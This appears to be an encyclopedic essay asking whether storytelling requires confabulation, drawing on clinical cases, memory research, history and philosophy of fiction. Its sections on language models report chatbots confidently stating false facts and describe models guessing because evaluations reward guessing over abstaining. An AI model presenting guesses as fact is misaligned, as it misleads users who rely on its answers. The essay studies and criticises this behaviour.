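# Confabulation and storytelling: whether a mind or machine that tells stories must make things up

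## What confabulation is, and the argument that storytelling needs it

Confabulation is presenting made-up content as fact without knowing it is made up or intending to deceive. The word comes from the Latin *fabula*, a story. Doctors first used it for patients with impaired memory. Psychologists and philosophers later applied it to healthy people, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of these writers think that confabulating is part of the ability to tell a coherent story, in both people and machines. If they are right, training an AI system to stop confabulating would make it a worse narrator.

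*Stranger than Fiction* (Bortolotti, 2017) describes Henry, a patient whose memory is impaired after damage to the front of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. When someone asks how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", though he has been married for 30 years. When the questioner asks how he can have four children after four months, Henry says that he adopted them, which is also false. Clinicians call his first wrong answer a primary confabulation. The adoption story is a secondary confabulation, because he produces it to defend the earlier claim. Henry is sincere throughout, and his explanation makes sense given what he believes.

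OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) offers a plainer case from a language model. The company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers. The chatbot confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. When they asked for his birthday, it gave three different dates, also wrong. The chatbot resembles Henry only in part, because his second answer supports his first, while the chatbot's three dates contradict one another.

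### Confabulation and its neighbours

The Russian psychiatrist Korsakoff first described confabulation in patients with amnesia, according to the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*. In 1901 Bonhoeffer divided it into a spontaneous, dream-like form and a "confabulation of embarrassment", in which the patient covers a gap in memory with parts of real memories from another time. Clinicians now mostly distinguish spontaneous confabulation from provoked confabulation, which occurs in answer to a question.

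Most confabulations are not bizarre. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* describes a patient, MG, who was waiting for a CT scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed the neurology department, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

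Researchers disagree about exactly how to define confabulation. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) reviews the usual definitions and finds that most require the content to be false and the speaker not to intend deception. But a confabulation can be true by luck. A patient with no access to the facts of his own life may happen to state his age correctly. Bortolotti therefore prefers definitions based on missing evidence. Bernecker thinks that this fails too, and uses causal history instead. For a memory to be genuine, what a person seems to remember must depend in the right way on what their mind stored at the time. All three approaches agree about Henry. Lucky guesses also matter for measurement, because a count of false statements misses confabulations that happen to be true.

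Lying differs from confabulation because the liar knows that the statement is false or unsupported. In an honest error, such as repeating a wrong date from an encyclopedia, the speaker has support for the statement, but the support is bad. Fiction is closer to confabulation, since a novelist's account of a murder has no more evidence behind it than Henry's account of the adoption. But the novelist does not assert the account, which would mean committing to its truth. Bortolotti describes confabulation as like fiction in its relation to the evidence and like history in its intention. Bernecker distinguishes confabulation from delusion, a related psychiatric phenomenon, on the ground that delusions by definition resist counter-evidence, while confabulations might not.

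The novelist, the liar and Henry all fabricate. Fabrication is used here as a neutral term for any content that a speaker or system produces without support from memory, evidence or a source, whether or not anyone presents it as fact. Every confabulation contains a fabrication, but most fabrications, such as plots, hypotheses and a child's excuses, are not confabulations.

### Language models and the word "hallucination"

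A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. *"Hallucinating" AIs Sound Creative, but Let's Not Celebrate Being Wrong*, by Oliver Bown, gives the example of "the tail that wags the", where "dog" is very likely but other words are possible. To write, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train it only to predict the next word, using huge amounts of text, and the result is called a base model. As OpenAI points out, this text has no labels marking which statements are true, so the model can learn what a birthday looks like without learning when a particular person's birthday is. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions, partly by rewarding responses that people prefer.

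AI researchers usually use the word "hallucination" for a false or unsupported statement that an AI system presents as fact. Bown gives an example from 2023, when he asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to complete the title of a 2004 paper by Keith Downing that begins "Development and the". The reply included the phrase "Evolution by Any Other Name?", which is the title of a different paper on a related subject. Bonhoeffer's embarrassed patients did something similar when they filled a gap in memory with real material from the wrong context.

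Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons for preferring that word to "hallucination". It does not suggest that a model perceives anything. They also think it is more considerate towards people with mental illness and makes it clearer that no malice is involved. And it fits the psychological evidence that healthy people invent details too. But while "hallucination" describes only an output, "confabulation" also implies that the speaker does not know the content is made up. A doctor can be fairly confident that this is true of Henry. Whether anything inside a language model registers that a date is only a guess is an open question, and using the word should not settle it.

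### The argument

No single author lays out the whole case that narrators must confabulate. Put together from what its defenders write, it has four premises, of which 2 and 4 are meant to follow from what precedes them:

1. No narrator has every fact that a coherent account calls for.
2. So a coherent account requires content that the narrator does not have.
3. Nothing can keep the process that supplies such content from presenting some of it as fact.
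4. So one can suppress confabulation only by weakening that process, and with it the ability to narrate.

A narrative here is an account, true or fictional, of events linked in time and by cause. A gap is something the account seems to need but the narrator does not know. Premise 1, that there are always gaps, is hard to deny. For example, nobody who tells the story of a marriage remembers every month of it.

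The step to premise 2 is questionable because it assumes that a narrator has to fill the gap. Henry could have said that he did not remember how long he had been married, and the rest of what he knew would have been at least as coherent. The phrase "content that the narrator does not have" is also ambiguous, because it could cover inferences from evidence as well as inventions. Someone who knows that a friend was in Paris on Monday and in Rome on Tuesday can infer that the friend travelled, without having seen the journey. If coherence requires only inferences of this kind, premise 2 is true, but it does not follow that the narrator must fabricate anything.

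Most of the dispute is about premise 3. Novelists are the obvious counterexample, since they fill gaps without taking the results for fact. A defender can answer that novelists set out to invent, whereas a person recalling last summer receives invented and remembered details together, with nothing to mark which is which. Bortolotti makes a related point, that people fail to admit ignorance because they are unaware of it. Premise 3 is therefore the claim that monitoring cannot work, where monitoring is the process of checking where a piece of content came from and whether the speaker can present it as fact.

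The words "some of it" are also ambiguous. On a weak reading, premise 3 means only that every narrator will occasionally mistakenly present an invention as fact. That is probably true, but premise 4 does not follow from it. A narrator might cut such slips from one in three to one in a thousand and tell stories as well as before. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs the stronger claim that the slips rise and fall with storytelling skill.

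### Three meanings of "suppressing"

In premise 4, suppressing confabulation can mean at least three different changes to a speaker or a system. Kalai's birthday can illustrate each of them.

- **Producing less.** The system comes up with fewer unsupported statements of any kind, in stories and brainstorming as well as in factual answers. It does not supply a false birthday for Kalai, and it may also struggle to supply one for a character in a short story.
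- **Asserting less.** The system can still come up with dates, but when someone asks for Kalai's real birthday it says that it does not know. AI researchers call this abstention.
- **Marking better.** The system offers a date and says that it is a guess. Careful historians do this when they write that a woman "may have" met her husband at the mill.

If suppression means producing fewer unsupported statements, premise 4 is close to true by definition, because fiction consists of such statements. If it means asserting fewer of them, the premise needs an argument that explains why declining to answer one kind of question should damage the answers to another. The premise is even harder to defend for marking, which leaves all of the content in place and changes only whether it is presented as fact.

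Evidence about one of these changes does not apply to the others. If a training method made a model's stories dull, that would count against the method, but if the method worked by cutting unsupported content in general, the finding would provide little evidence about labels. However, a developer who aims for fewer false assertions may get less invention everywhere, because the training signal is crude. That would matter to anyone training a model, but it would show a limit of current methods rather than that storytelling must involve confabulation, as the argument claims.

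### Who defends the argument, and who rejects it

Sui and colleagues come nearest to defending the whole argument. They warn that dismissing confabulation without reflection could remove from language models capacities "central to communication and sense-making". Their case rests mostly on what stories do for people. They cite the communication theorist Walter Fisher, who held that people communicate chiefly through stories and judge them by whether they are coherent and fit what the listener already knows. They also cite work on patients who use narrative to make sense of serious illness. In their own measurements, chatbot-style replies that annotators had labelled as hallucinated read more like stories than truthful ones did. They expressly decline to claim that this story-like quality causes the coherence that accompanies it.

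The paper's argument depends heavily on its definition of confabulation as a "narrative impulse" to arrange the information at hand into self-consistent stories, even where there are not enough details to do so. This definition doesn't require the storyteller to present the result as fact. It also makes the ability to tell stories part of confabulation, so it is no surprise that removing confabulation would harm storytelling. The benefits the paper lists don't require false assertion either. A patient can come to terms with an illness by telling its story truthfully. The paper mentions the discovery of new proteins as a use for hallucination, but a designed protein is a proposal that a laboratory can test. In this report's terms, the paper makes a good case for fabrication but a much weaker one for confabulation.

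A broader version of the view has circulated among writers on AI since 2022. In this version, confabulation is a normal feature of human memory, which rebuilds the past from pieces and fills the gaps with plausible material. A person's sense of having caused an action would likewise rest on a story that the mind composes afterwards, and that story would only have to be consistent. Confabulation in language models would then be an exaggerated form of an ordinary human habit. Some memory researchers have made statements that encourage this view. Bernecker quotes Bernstein and Loftus, who write that "all human memory is false to some degree".

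Bernecker does not accept the inference, for the good reason that memory can change what it stores without making it false. A person who saw a blue jay in a mulberry tree and later remembers a bird in a tree has lost detail, but the memory is still true. So the fact that memory is constructive does not show that it is confabulatory. To show that, one would need to know which changes memory makes and how often it adds something that was never there.

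Bortolotti's support is more cautious. She argues that confabulating helps people see themselves as competent and coherent and keeps conversation going, and that saying "I don't know" would often do this less well. The main drawback she identifies is that one ill-grounded claim commits the speaker to others. She concludes that anyone who tries to reduce confabulation should consider what will take over its useful role. This assumes that something else could fill that role, but premise 4, applied to people's accounts of themselves, would make that doubtful.

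The best-known remarks on this side come from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. At a Salesforce conference in September 2023, the software company's chief executive, Marc Benioff, asked him about the hardest part of the hallucination problem. In the exchange, carried by the Ask More of AI podcast *The Future of Trusted AI with Marc Benioff and Sam Altman*, Altman replied that much of the value of these systems is "heavily related to the fact that they do hallucinate", since databases already serve people who want to look something up. He said developers could make a model say only what it was completely sure of, but it would lose "the magic that people like so much". ITPro's *OpenAI's Sam Altman* put the word "magic" in its headline. It also reported that Benioff had called hallucinations "lies" in a keynote speech, though a false statement is a lie only if whoever makes it knows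 it is false.

Altman's full answer supports the argument less than the headline did. He said that users want a model to be creative when they ask for creativity and factual when they ask for facts, and that OpenAI was working on this. That effort assumes premise 3 is false. He called it naive to impose a blanket rule against saying anything uncertain, which would forbid stories and labelled guesses as well as false birthdays. He later said that intelligence involves being able to hallucinate and have novel ideas, together with "a feedback loop to test those".

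Bown, who studies creative computing at the University of New South Wales, answered Altman later that year. He observed that people are rather good at being creative without getting their facts wrong: "Our brains can freewheel generative ideation without mistaking our imagination for fact." He explained this by dividing creative work into generating and evaluating. Creative problems have no known method of solution, so people produce many candidates and then judge them. The rules of brainstorming make this division explicit, since participants aim for quantity first and put off judgement until later. A mind that works like this can invent freely and still be strict about what it believes.

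This is a strong objection to premise 3 for people, but Bown's essay is less encouraging about machines. He wrote that one might as well call everything GPT produces a hallucination, because the model does not check its words against any outside perception. He saw it as a powerful generator that leaves the final judging to the user. To show what happens when nobody judges, he cited a supermarket's recipe app that recommended a refreshing drink whose ingredients would give off chlorine gas. The customers had asked for something original, but a recipe still implies that the result is fit to drink, so a request for creativity does not by itself stop the output from making assertions. Bown did not think GPT would always lack outside checks, and he noted that one version could already run the code it wrote and adjust its next step to the result.

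By 2025 OpenAI was blunter on this point than its chief executive had been. Its statement that year lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions and says they are not, because a language model can abstain when it is uncertain. Sui and colleagues had cited a 2023 paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala to support the idea that hallucination may be a statistical necessity, yet both men contributed to the 2025 statement. The two positions may be compatible if the errors arise when a model learns to predict text and later training can teach it when to abstain. OpenAI concedes that later training has not fully succeeded in this, and blames tests that reward guessing. The statement is about questions with right answers, and does not address whether a model that abstains more often still tells a good story, which a defender of premise 4 would want to know.

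Scott Alexander's 2026 essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* also points to incentives. He argues that AI systems say false things for the same reason he used to fill in bubble C on multiple-choice tests when he did not know the answer. If the comparison is exact, it counts against the word "confabulation" as well as "hallucination", because a pupil who fills in C knows he is guessing. A system in that position would already know when it was guessing, and would lack only a reason to mark its guesses as guesses.

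Sui and Duede have since narrowed their claim. In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) propose using language models to fill gaps in archives where social and political inequality has kept people out of the record. They say that confabulations can be useful "if carefully bounded", and they want the resulting narratives to stay tied to the evidence and speculation to stay distinct from historical accuracy. A historian who knows that the model has conjectured an event, and tells readers so, is using it for marked fabrication. Bown could accept that use without changing his view.

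## What a narrator can do with a gap

A woman knows that she left home at eight, stood on a railway platform at nine and reached her office at eleven. She remembers nothing else about the morning. Most people who hear this will assume that she caught a train, though she has not mentioned one, and they may wonder why she took so long. They can infer the train from general knowledge of how people travel to work, but that knowledge does not explain the delay.

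Premise 1 plainly holds for her. If premise 2 also holds, a coherent account would need content she does not have. Whether it holds depends on what people can do when they come to a gap. Psychologists have studied what people do, mainly by having them read short stories and retell them later.

### Filling in the usual steps

A schema is a person's stored knowledge of what a kind of thing or event is usually like. A script is a schema for a routine activity. Roger Schank and Robert Abelson proposed scripts in 1977, partly to explain how readers understand texts that leave out most of what happens. One of their examples is eating in a restaurant, which has standard roles (customer, waiter, cook), props (menu, bill) and order of events, with each step making the next one possible.

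Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, illustrate the idea with a three-line story in which John goes to a restaurant, orders lasagna, and later pays and leaves. Readers can easily tell that John ate the lasagna and that someone brought him a bill. If he turns up later with tomato stains on his shirt, they can guess why. People largely share these scripts. When 33 Stanford students listed the usual actions in a restaurant visit, they produced 730 entries, and only four were actions that nobody else had listed.

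The researchers then tested whether scripts change what people remember reading. Eighteen students each read 18 stories of about eight lines, based on nine routines. In one story, John feels ill and decides to see the doctor, checks in with the receptionist, looks at magazines, undresses for the nurse and gets a prescription. No line describes him arriving. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down each story as close to word for word as they could. When they had read only one story about a routine, they recalled about 4.2 actions per story, and 19% of these were typical of the routine but absent from the text. The share was 31% when they had read two stories about the routine (a visit to a dentist as well as a doctor, say) and 28% when they had read three.

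These percentages include safe inferences, so they shouldn't be read as rates of fabrication. If John checked in with the receptionist, he must have arrived. A student who writes that he arrived has misreported the wording of the text but made a safe inference about John. Most of the missing steps in a routine can be inferred this safely, which fits the innocent reading of premise 2, that coherence requires inferences but not inventions.

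In a recognition test, 45 other students rated sentences from 1 (very sure they had not read the sentence) to 7 (very sure they had). When they had read one story about a routine, sentences from the text averaged 5.46, typical but unstated actions 3.91, and false sentences 1.71. When they had read three, the unstated actions averaged 4.81. Some of these actions did not follow from the story. For example, students might read that a hygienist x-rayed Bill's teeth at the dentist's, then be asked whether they had read that a nurse checked John's blood pressure and weight. Ratings for such actions averaged 2.73 when the students had read one story from the routine and 4.73 when they had read more. Bower and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the data and had not balanced the items for the comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the script did lead readers to add an event,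 since nothing about John's visit implies that anyone took his blood pressure.

In their explanation, reading a story leaves two traces: a record of the particular sentences and heightened activity in the general script. That activity is strongest for actions in the text but also spreads to the rest of the routine. When asked about an action, the reader first looks for the sentence, and a match produces a quick and confident yes. If the record of the sentence has faded, the reader falls back on the script and can tell only that the action fits and seems recently familiar. Monitoring then fails because familiarity does not show where the action came from. But on this model the reader is also less confident in such cases, and a speaker who notices that could add "I think".

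The same researchers point out that a script alone makes a very dull story. When they asked students to write "a completely common, boring story" about a lecture, the students tended to write interesting stories about boring lectures. In their last experiment, 24 students read routines with obstacles, errors and distractions added. They recalled 53% of these interruptions, 38% of the routine actions and 32% of the irrelevant details. The woman on the platform has a script for commuting, but it supplies only the parts that a listener could supply anyway, such as the ticket and the train doors. It contains nothing about the missing hour, which would be the point of the story.

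Motives may distort recall more than routines do. Owens, Bower and Black (1979), in *The "soap opera" effect in story recall*, had people read about a character's dull activities. Readers who knew what was worrying the character, such as an unwanted pregnancy, distorted many of the actions when they recalled them. Looking for a motive is closer to storytelling than knowing how a visit to the doctor goes, so this study is better evidence than the script experiments for a link between narrative and invention.

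### Bartlett and "The War of the Ghosts"

The classic evidence that people alter stories to make sense of them comes from Frederic Bartlett, a Cambridge psychologist, who began his experiments in 1913 and described them in *Remembering* (1932). He gave students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", which he chose because it lacked the rational order that educated English readers expected (Wagoner, 2015, *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology*). In the tale, two young men hunting seals meet warriors in a canoe, and one of the men joins their raid. During the raid he hears a warrior say that he has been hit, but he feels nothing and concludes that his companions are ghosts. He goes home and tells everyone. At sunrise something black comes out of his mouth and he dies.

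The participants read the tale twice and wrote it down from memory about 15 minutes later. They did so again at longer and longer intervals, in one case after ten years. Few reproduced it accurately. "Hunting seals" became "fishing", and "canoes" became "boats". Many took the black thing to be the man's breath, and at least one took it to be his soul. A participant who could not understand why a wounded man felt nothing decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan. Bartlett called such changes rationalisation, meaning that people give strange material a familiar setting where it no longer puzzles them.

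People often rationalised without noticing. In other cases, Wagoner reports, the new meaning appeared at first only in what participants told Bartlett about their own thinking, and then replaced the original in later versions. This matters for premise 3, the claim that nothing can keep invented content from passing as fact, because these participants could at first tell their interpretation from the text and later lost the distinction.

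They also left out a great deal, including the names of places, the excuse about having no arrows, and much of what they could not explain. Their versions became more coherent partly because they became shorter. Premise 2 does not allow for such omissions. A narrator who cannot explain an event can sometimes leave it out, and the account then no longer needs the explanation. The woman, for example, could say only that she got to work at eleven.

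Bartlett's study is weak by present standards. He published selected examples with few numbers, and he did not vary one condition while holding the others constant, as later psychologists complained. He also played down accuracy, because he wanted people to remember as they would in ordinary life. In 1967 Gauld and Stephenson suggested that his participants might have deliberately made things up to cover what they had forgotten. When Gauld and Stephenson told people to write down only what they were sure of, they found few errors. But they asked for the story immediately after people had heard it and counted only extreme departures as errors, so they were unlikely to find many.

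Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed his procedure much more closely. They tested people after 15 minutes, after a week and, when they could find them again, after six months. People remembered less each time, and distortions made up a growing proportion of what they remembered. After long delays they also added statements that had no counterpart in the tale. According to Wagoner, the researchers gave some participants strict instructions and others loose ones. The instructions seemed to matter at the first test but made no difference a week later. Telling narrators to be careful may therefore not be enough. A warning helps people who can still tell the text from their own additions, and after a week these participants perhaps no longer could.

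Retelling need not make a story worse. In *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, Wheeler and Roediger found that the time between tests was the main reason people in some experiments remembered more with each test while Bartlett's participants remembered less. *Misremembering Bartlett (2002)* argues that neither his experiments nor his theory justify calling memory inherently unreliable, and that he described cases of impressively accurate recall. He had also picked a tale that was bound to give English readers trouble. Because these experiments tested memory for texts, they cannot settle how often people misremember their own lives.

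In a 1959 study that Wagoner describes, a psychologist named Paul wrote a version of the tale with the missing links put in, and people remembered it more easily and accurately than the original. They did better still with a story about secretaries, which had familiar characters and actions. Paul also found that some people, whom he called importers, added material to tie the story together, while others, the skeletonizers, stripped it down and broke it up. The difference was stable enough for him to predict how a story would change as it passed along a chain of people who were all one type. So not everyone fills gaps, but the skeletonizers' versions were more fragmented, and a defender of premise 2 could fairly say that they lost coherence because the gaps were left unfilled.

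Reconstruction can also recover correct details. Wagoner and Gillespie had pairs of people remember the tale together. In one pair, a man said that the two characters were hunting, his partner objected that they were looking for seals, and the first man then arrived at "hunting seals", which was correct. They worked this out by proposing something and checking it, much as Bown described creative work. Other participants added that the hero was himself a ghost, which has no direct basis in the tale. Wagoner and Gillespie suspect that these participants borrowed the idea from films with that twist, such as *The Sixth Sense*.

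### Four accounts of one morning

All this shows that people often fill gaps and sometimes forget that they did. Premise 2 is the stronger claim that a coherent account requires filling them. The woman on the platform has at least four ways to tell her story.

- She can leave the gap. "I left home at eight and was on the platform at nine. I got to work at eleven. I don't remember what happened in between."
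- She can mark a conjecture. "I left home at eight and was on the platform at nine, but I didn't get to work until eleven, so I suppose the train was late."
- She can invent openly, in a short story. "She left home at eight. On the platform a man she had not seen since school asked her to hold his dog. By the time he came back the train had gone, and she reached her desk at eleven."
- She can invent and present the result as fact. "I left home at eight and was on the platform at nine. They cancelled my train because of a signal failure, and I got to work at eleven."

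Only the account with the signal failure can be confabulation, because it is the only one in which she presents made-up content as fact. It is a lie if she made up the signal failure knowingly, perhaps because her manager is listening. If she seems to remember the announcement as she speaks, she is confabulating.

All four accounts put the events in an order that a listener can follow, and none contradicts itself. If that is enough for coherence, the narrator can leave the gap and premise 2 is false. A stricter standard would also require a cause for the late arrival. The account with the gap fails that standard, but the conjecture about the late train and the short story about the dog both pass, and neither presents an invention as fact. The stricter standard does require content that she does not have, but she can supply it without asserting that it is true.

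A guess may well make a weaker story than a plain statement. "I suppose the train was late" has less force than "they cancelled my train", and a speaker who hedged every sentence would be tiresome. But this is a point about style, and it applies to only one clause in her account, since she knows the other three facts and can state them flatly.

### Gaps that stories leave open

Writers of fiction leave gaps all the time, although they could fill any one of them. The Polish philosopher Roman Ingarden explained in *The Literary Work of Art* (1931) why they could not fill them all. A real table is made of some material, whether or not anyone knows which, but a table in a novel has no definite material unless the author gives it one. No finite number of sentences can settle every property of everything in a book. Ingarden called these missing properties places of indeterminacy. Readers fill in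 some of them, usually without noticing, and two readers can picture quite different tables without either misreading the book.

In *The Act of Reading* (1976), the German literary theorist Wolfgang Iser was more interested in missing connections than in missing properties. One such gap is a jump between scenes that the author does not explain. Readers have to work out how the scenes belong together, and Iser thought this work is much of what draws them into a story. He used Dickens's serials as an example. An instalment would break off at a moment of suspense, and readers had to imagine how the story might go on. In Iser's view, they often enjoyed a novel more in this form than as a finished book.

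If Iser is right, a gap in the right place makes a story better, so an account that leaves one can be more than barely coherent. This applies only partly to true stories. Readers can't be wrong about what a table is made of if the novelist never specified it, but there is a fact about why the woman was late, and a listener who fills in the reason may get it wrong. A narrator who leaves a gap without saying so therefore passes some of the risk of error to the audience, who may fill it using the same scripts as everyone else. The woman at least warns her listeners when she says that she does not remember.

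### Historians and the marked guess

Premise 1 applies especially to historians, because most of the people they write about left few or no records. *The Return of Martin Guerre* (1983), by the American historian Natalie Zemon Davis, is a good test of how far a historian can go with conjecture that is labelled as such. Martin Guerre, a peasant from Artigat in the foothills of the Pyrenees, left his wife Bertrande de Rols in 1548. Eight years later Arnaud du Tilh arrived and claimed to be Martin. Bertrande accepted him, and they lived together for more than three years. Then Martin's uncle took Arnaud to court. The judges in Toulouse were close to deciding for Arnaud when the real Martin appeared, now with a wooden leg. Arnaud was hanged in 1560.

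The main source is a book by Jean de Coras, one of the judges, who treated Bertrande as deceived by Arnaud. Davis argued that Bertrande knew, or soon realised, that he was not her husband, and that she helped him to pass as Martin. Davis had some grounds for this. A wife would probably notice that she was in bed with a different man, and at the first trial Bertrande stayed silent when Arnaud said that he would accept death if she swore he was not Martin. Davis relied on what was known about other peasants of the region for much of what Bertrande might have thought and wanted. In her introduction, Davis says that her account is partly her own invention, "held tightly in check by the voices of the past".

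In 1988 the historian Robert Finlay accused Davis, in the *American Historical Review*, of inventing a Bertrande whom the sources do not support. He argued that Coras and the court had thought her a victim, and that a historian's ideas about what peasant women were like have to give way to the documents. Davis replied in the same issue with "On the Lame". She argued that Coras's book was full of doubt and mixed feelings about the case, and that Finlay read it too literally. She said she was willing to settle for conjectural knowledge and possible truth until she could get something better.

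Davis has the stronger case that historians may conjecture, since Finlay's own view, that Bertrande was fooled for three years, is also an inference about her state of mind. But Finlay has a point that Davis doesn't always mark her conjectures. She often writes "perhaps" and "may have", but at the crucial moment she states as fact that Bertrande helped Arnaud become her husband, by explicit or tacit agreement. A general warning in an introduction does not tell the reader which later sentences it covers. Bartlett's participants also turned private interpretations into parts of the tale, but Davis knew what she was doing and could defend it when challenged, so her book is not confabulation. It shows that a long, absorbing narrative can rest on conjecture, but that the author has to keep marking the conjecture even where a flat statement would read better.

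Davis had met the problem before, as an adviser on the 1982 film about the case. In the preface to her book, she asks where the film had room for the "perhapses" and "may-have-beens" that historians use when evidence runs short. An actress has to play Bertrande as knowing, not knowing, or ambiguous, and she can't tell the audience that her choice is a guess. Some ways of telling a story, such as film, therefore make it harder to mark a guess, but prose does not. The title of Davis's reply comes from an essay by Montaigne, who discussed the case and thought Coras had been too bold in condemning Arnaud to death. Montaigne wished that courts could sometimes declare that they did not understand a matter.

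### What the form of a story adds

Hayden White, an American theorist of history, would have thought that even careful use of "perhaps" leaves the main problem unsolved, because in his view historians add something to the record merely by telling it as a story. His 1980 essay "The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality" discusses the Annals of Saint Gall, a medieval list of years with brief entries beside some of them. The entry for 709 records a hard winter and the death of a duke, and the entry for 712 records floods. Beside 732 the annalist notes that Charles fought the Saracens at Poitiers on a Saturday, without adding who won or why they fought. Many years have no entry. A modern historian would turn this into a story with a central subject, a beginning and an end, but White argues that the record contains none of these. He thinks real events do not come with "coherence,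 integrity, fullness, and closure", and that people who find these qualities in history have put them there.

White also argued that historians can tell the same events as different kinds of story. Michelet told the French Revolution as a triumph of the human spirit and Tocqueville told it as something closer to tragedy, and White denied that they differed because one knew more of the facts. If he is right, premise 2 holds for every narrative, even if its author is careful about each statement, because the plot itself is content that the record lacks.

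The philosopher David Carr answered in *Time, Narrative, and History* (1986) that people's lives already have some of this structure before anyone writes about them. People form plans, carry them out and succeed or fail. The woman's morning has an end because she set out to get to work and got there, and no historian had to impose that end on three disconnected events. Noël Carroll added in 1990 that selecting and arranging events is not the same as making them up. A historian who leaves out the floods of 712 has made a choice, but every sentence in the book may still be true, and so may its causal claims.

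These replies deal with most of White's case, but an author can still mislead through arrangement alone. Suppose the woman says, "I got to work at eleven, and on Friday they fired me." Both halves may be true, and most listeners will conclude that she was fired for being late. If she believes this without evidence, she has confabulated a cause without inventing any events. Someone checking her account fact by fact would miss it. As with the late train, she can say that she does not know why they fired her and still tell a story about losing a job.

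### Inventing without asserting

The woman's short story about the man and his dog depends on being able to utter sentences in the form of statements without vouching for them. The American philosopher John Searle offered an account of this in "The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse" (1975). In his account, someone who asserts something is committed, among other things, to its being true, to being able to give evidence or reasons for it if asked, and to believing it. Searle compared a newspaper report with a passage from a novel by Iris Murdoch. An editor could fault the reporter for failing to meet any of these commitments, but nobody would fault Murdoch for lacking evidence about her characters. In Searle's view, she pretends to make assertions, with no intention to deceive, under conventions that suspend the usual commitments. An author can also make genuine assertions within a work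 of fiction. Searle took the opening remark of *Anna Karenina*, about happy and unhappy families, to be a genuine assertion by Tolstoy.

Kendall Walton objected in *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) that this account fits only works made of words. A sculptor who carves a centaur has made a fiction, but is not pretending to assert anything. Walton started instead from children's games. If children agree that tree stumps are bears, then a stump behind a bush is a bear in the game, even before anyone finds it. He called the stumps props, meaning objects that determine what the players are to imagine. Novels and statues are also props, made for games of make-believe.

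Walton's theory has the opposite weakness, because it counts too much as fiction. The philosopher Stacie Friend points out that much non-fiction also invites readers to imagine what it describes. A good history of a battle makes them picture the mud and the noise while claiming that the battle took place. So an invitation to imagine cannot distinguish a novel from a history.

One can accept both objections and still keep the part of Searle's account that matters for confabulation. Whether or not pretended assertion is a good definition of fiction, his list of commitments describes what a speaker takes on by presenting something as fact. A novelist doesn't take on those commitments and can invent as much as she likes. But novelists, historians and people trying to remember their journey to work all use imagination, so how vividly someone pictures an event is a poor guide to whether it happened.

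Searle also claimed that no feature of a text's wording or meaning is enough to identify it as fiction. The woman could write the sentences about the signal failure in a novel or say the same sentences to her manager. Whether they are fiction or a factual claim depends on how she means them and what her audience can expect from the setting, such as a title page or a meeting about punctuality. People usually know whether they are telling fiction or making a factual claim, even if they sometimes lose track of where a particular detail came from. It is harder to establish whether a language model keeps any such distinction, since its words alone cannot show it.

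## Whether memory errors come with the ability to imagine

Premise 3 is that nothing can keep a narrator from presenting some invented content as fact. Its best biological support comes from research on episodic memory, the memory of particular events one has lived through. According to one influential theory, people remember the past and imagine the future by much the same process, and the flexibility that helps them imagine also causes some of their memory errors. If so, anyone who could never misremember would also be poor at imagining.

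The psychologists Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis proposed this theory in 2007 and called it the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. The brain does not store an event as a single recording. It stores elements such as people, places and objects, and to remember the event is to put them back together.
2. People also need to imagine events that have not happened, so that they can plan. The future rarely repeats the past exactly, so they have to combine elements from several past events.
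3. A memory that keeps these elements separable is better for this purpose than a store of fixed recordings.
4. But the same recombining can go wrong when someone is trying to remember. An element of one event may turn up in the memory of another, or a person may take something imagined for something that happened.

A man planning his sister's wedding might picture the day by combining his sister, a village hall he knows and the rain at a cousin's wedding. Years later, the same process could put that rain into his memory of his sister's wedding, even though it was dry.

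The first three steps explain why memory might work this way. Only the fourth is about error, and it is limited to the claim that elements can end up in the wrong event. Premise 3 also depends on how often this happens and whether the man could notice.

There is good evidence that remembering and imagining overlap. People describe both past and future events in more detail when the events are closer to the present. Older adults give fewer details than younger adults about both their past and their imagined future, and patients with Alzheimer's disease show the same pattern. Brain scans show many of the same regions active in both tasks, including the hippocampus, a structure deep in each side of the brain that people need to form new memories of events. The review *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future* finds that the hypothesis explains this overlap well. The hypothesis does not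 explain why patients with a damaged hippocampus also have such trouble finding their way around.

### Imagination and narrative in people with amnesia

If remembering and imagining share a process, brain damage that ruins one should also harm the other. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007), in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*, tested this with five patients who had amnesia after damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients and ten healthy people imagined ten scenes, such as a beach, a museum and a meeting with a friend, and described them aloud. The researchers told everyone to make up something new rather than describe a memory.

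They then scored each scene for richness on a scale from 0 to 60. The patients averaged 27.5 and the healthy people 45.1. One patient, imagining a beach, could hear seagulls and feel sand but see only blue. Others reported separate images that did not join up into a place. The researchers gave one patient pictures, sounds and smells to work with, but his scenes did not improve. They concluded that the hippocampus supplies the spatial setting that holds a scene together, whether a person remembers the scene or invents it.

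The patients nevertheless rated their scenes 3.5 out of 5 for vividness, close to the healthy people's 3.9. Hassabis and colleagues could not rule out that the two groups used the scale differently. But if both groups used it the same way, the patients did not notice how little they had imagined.

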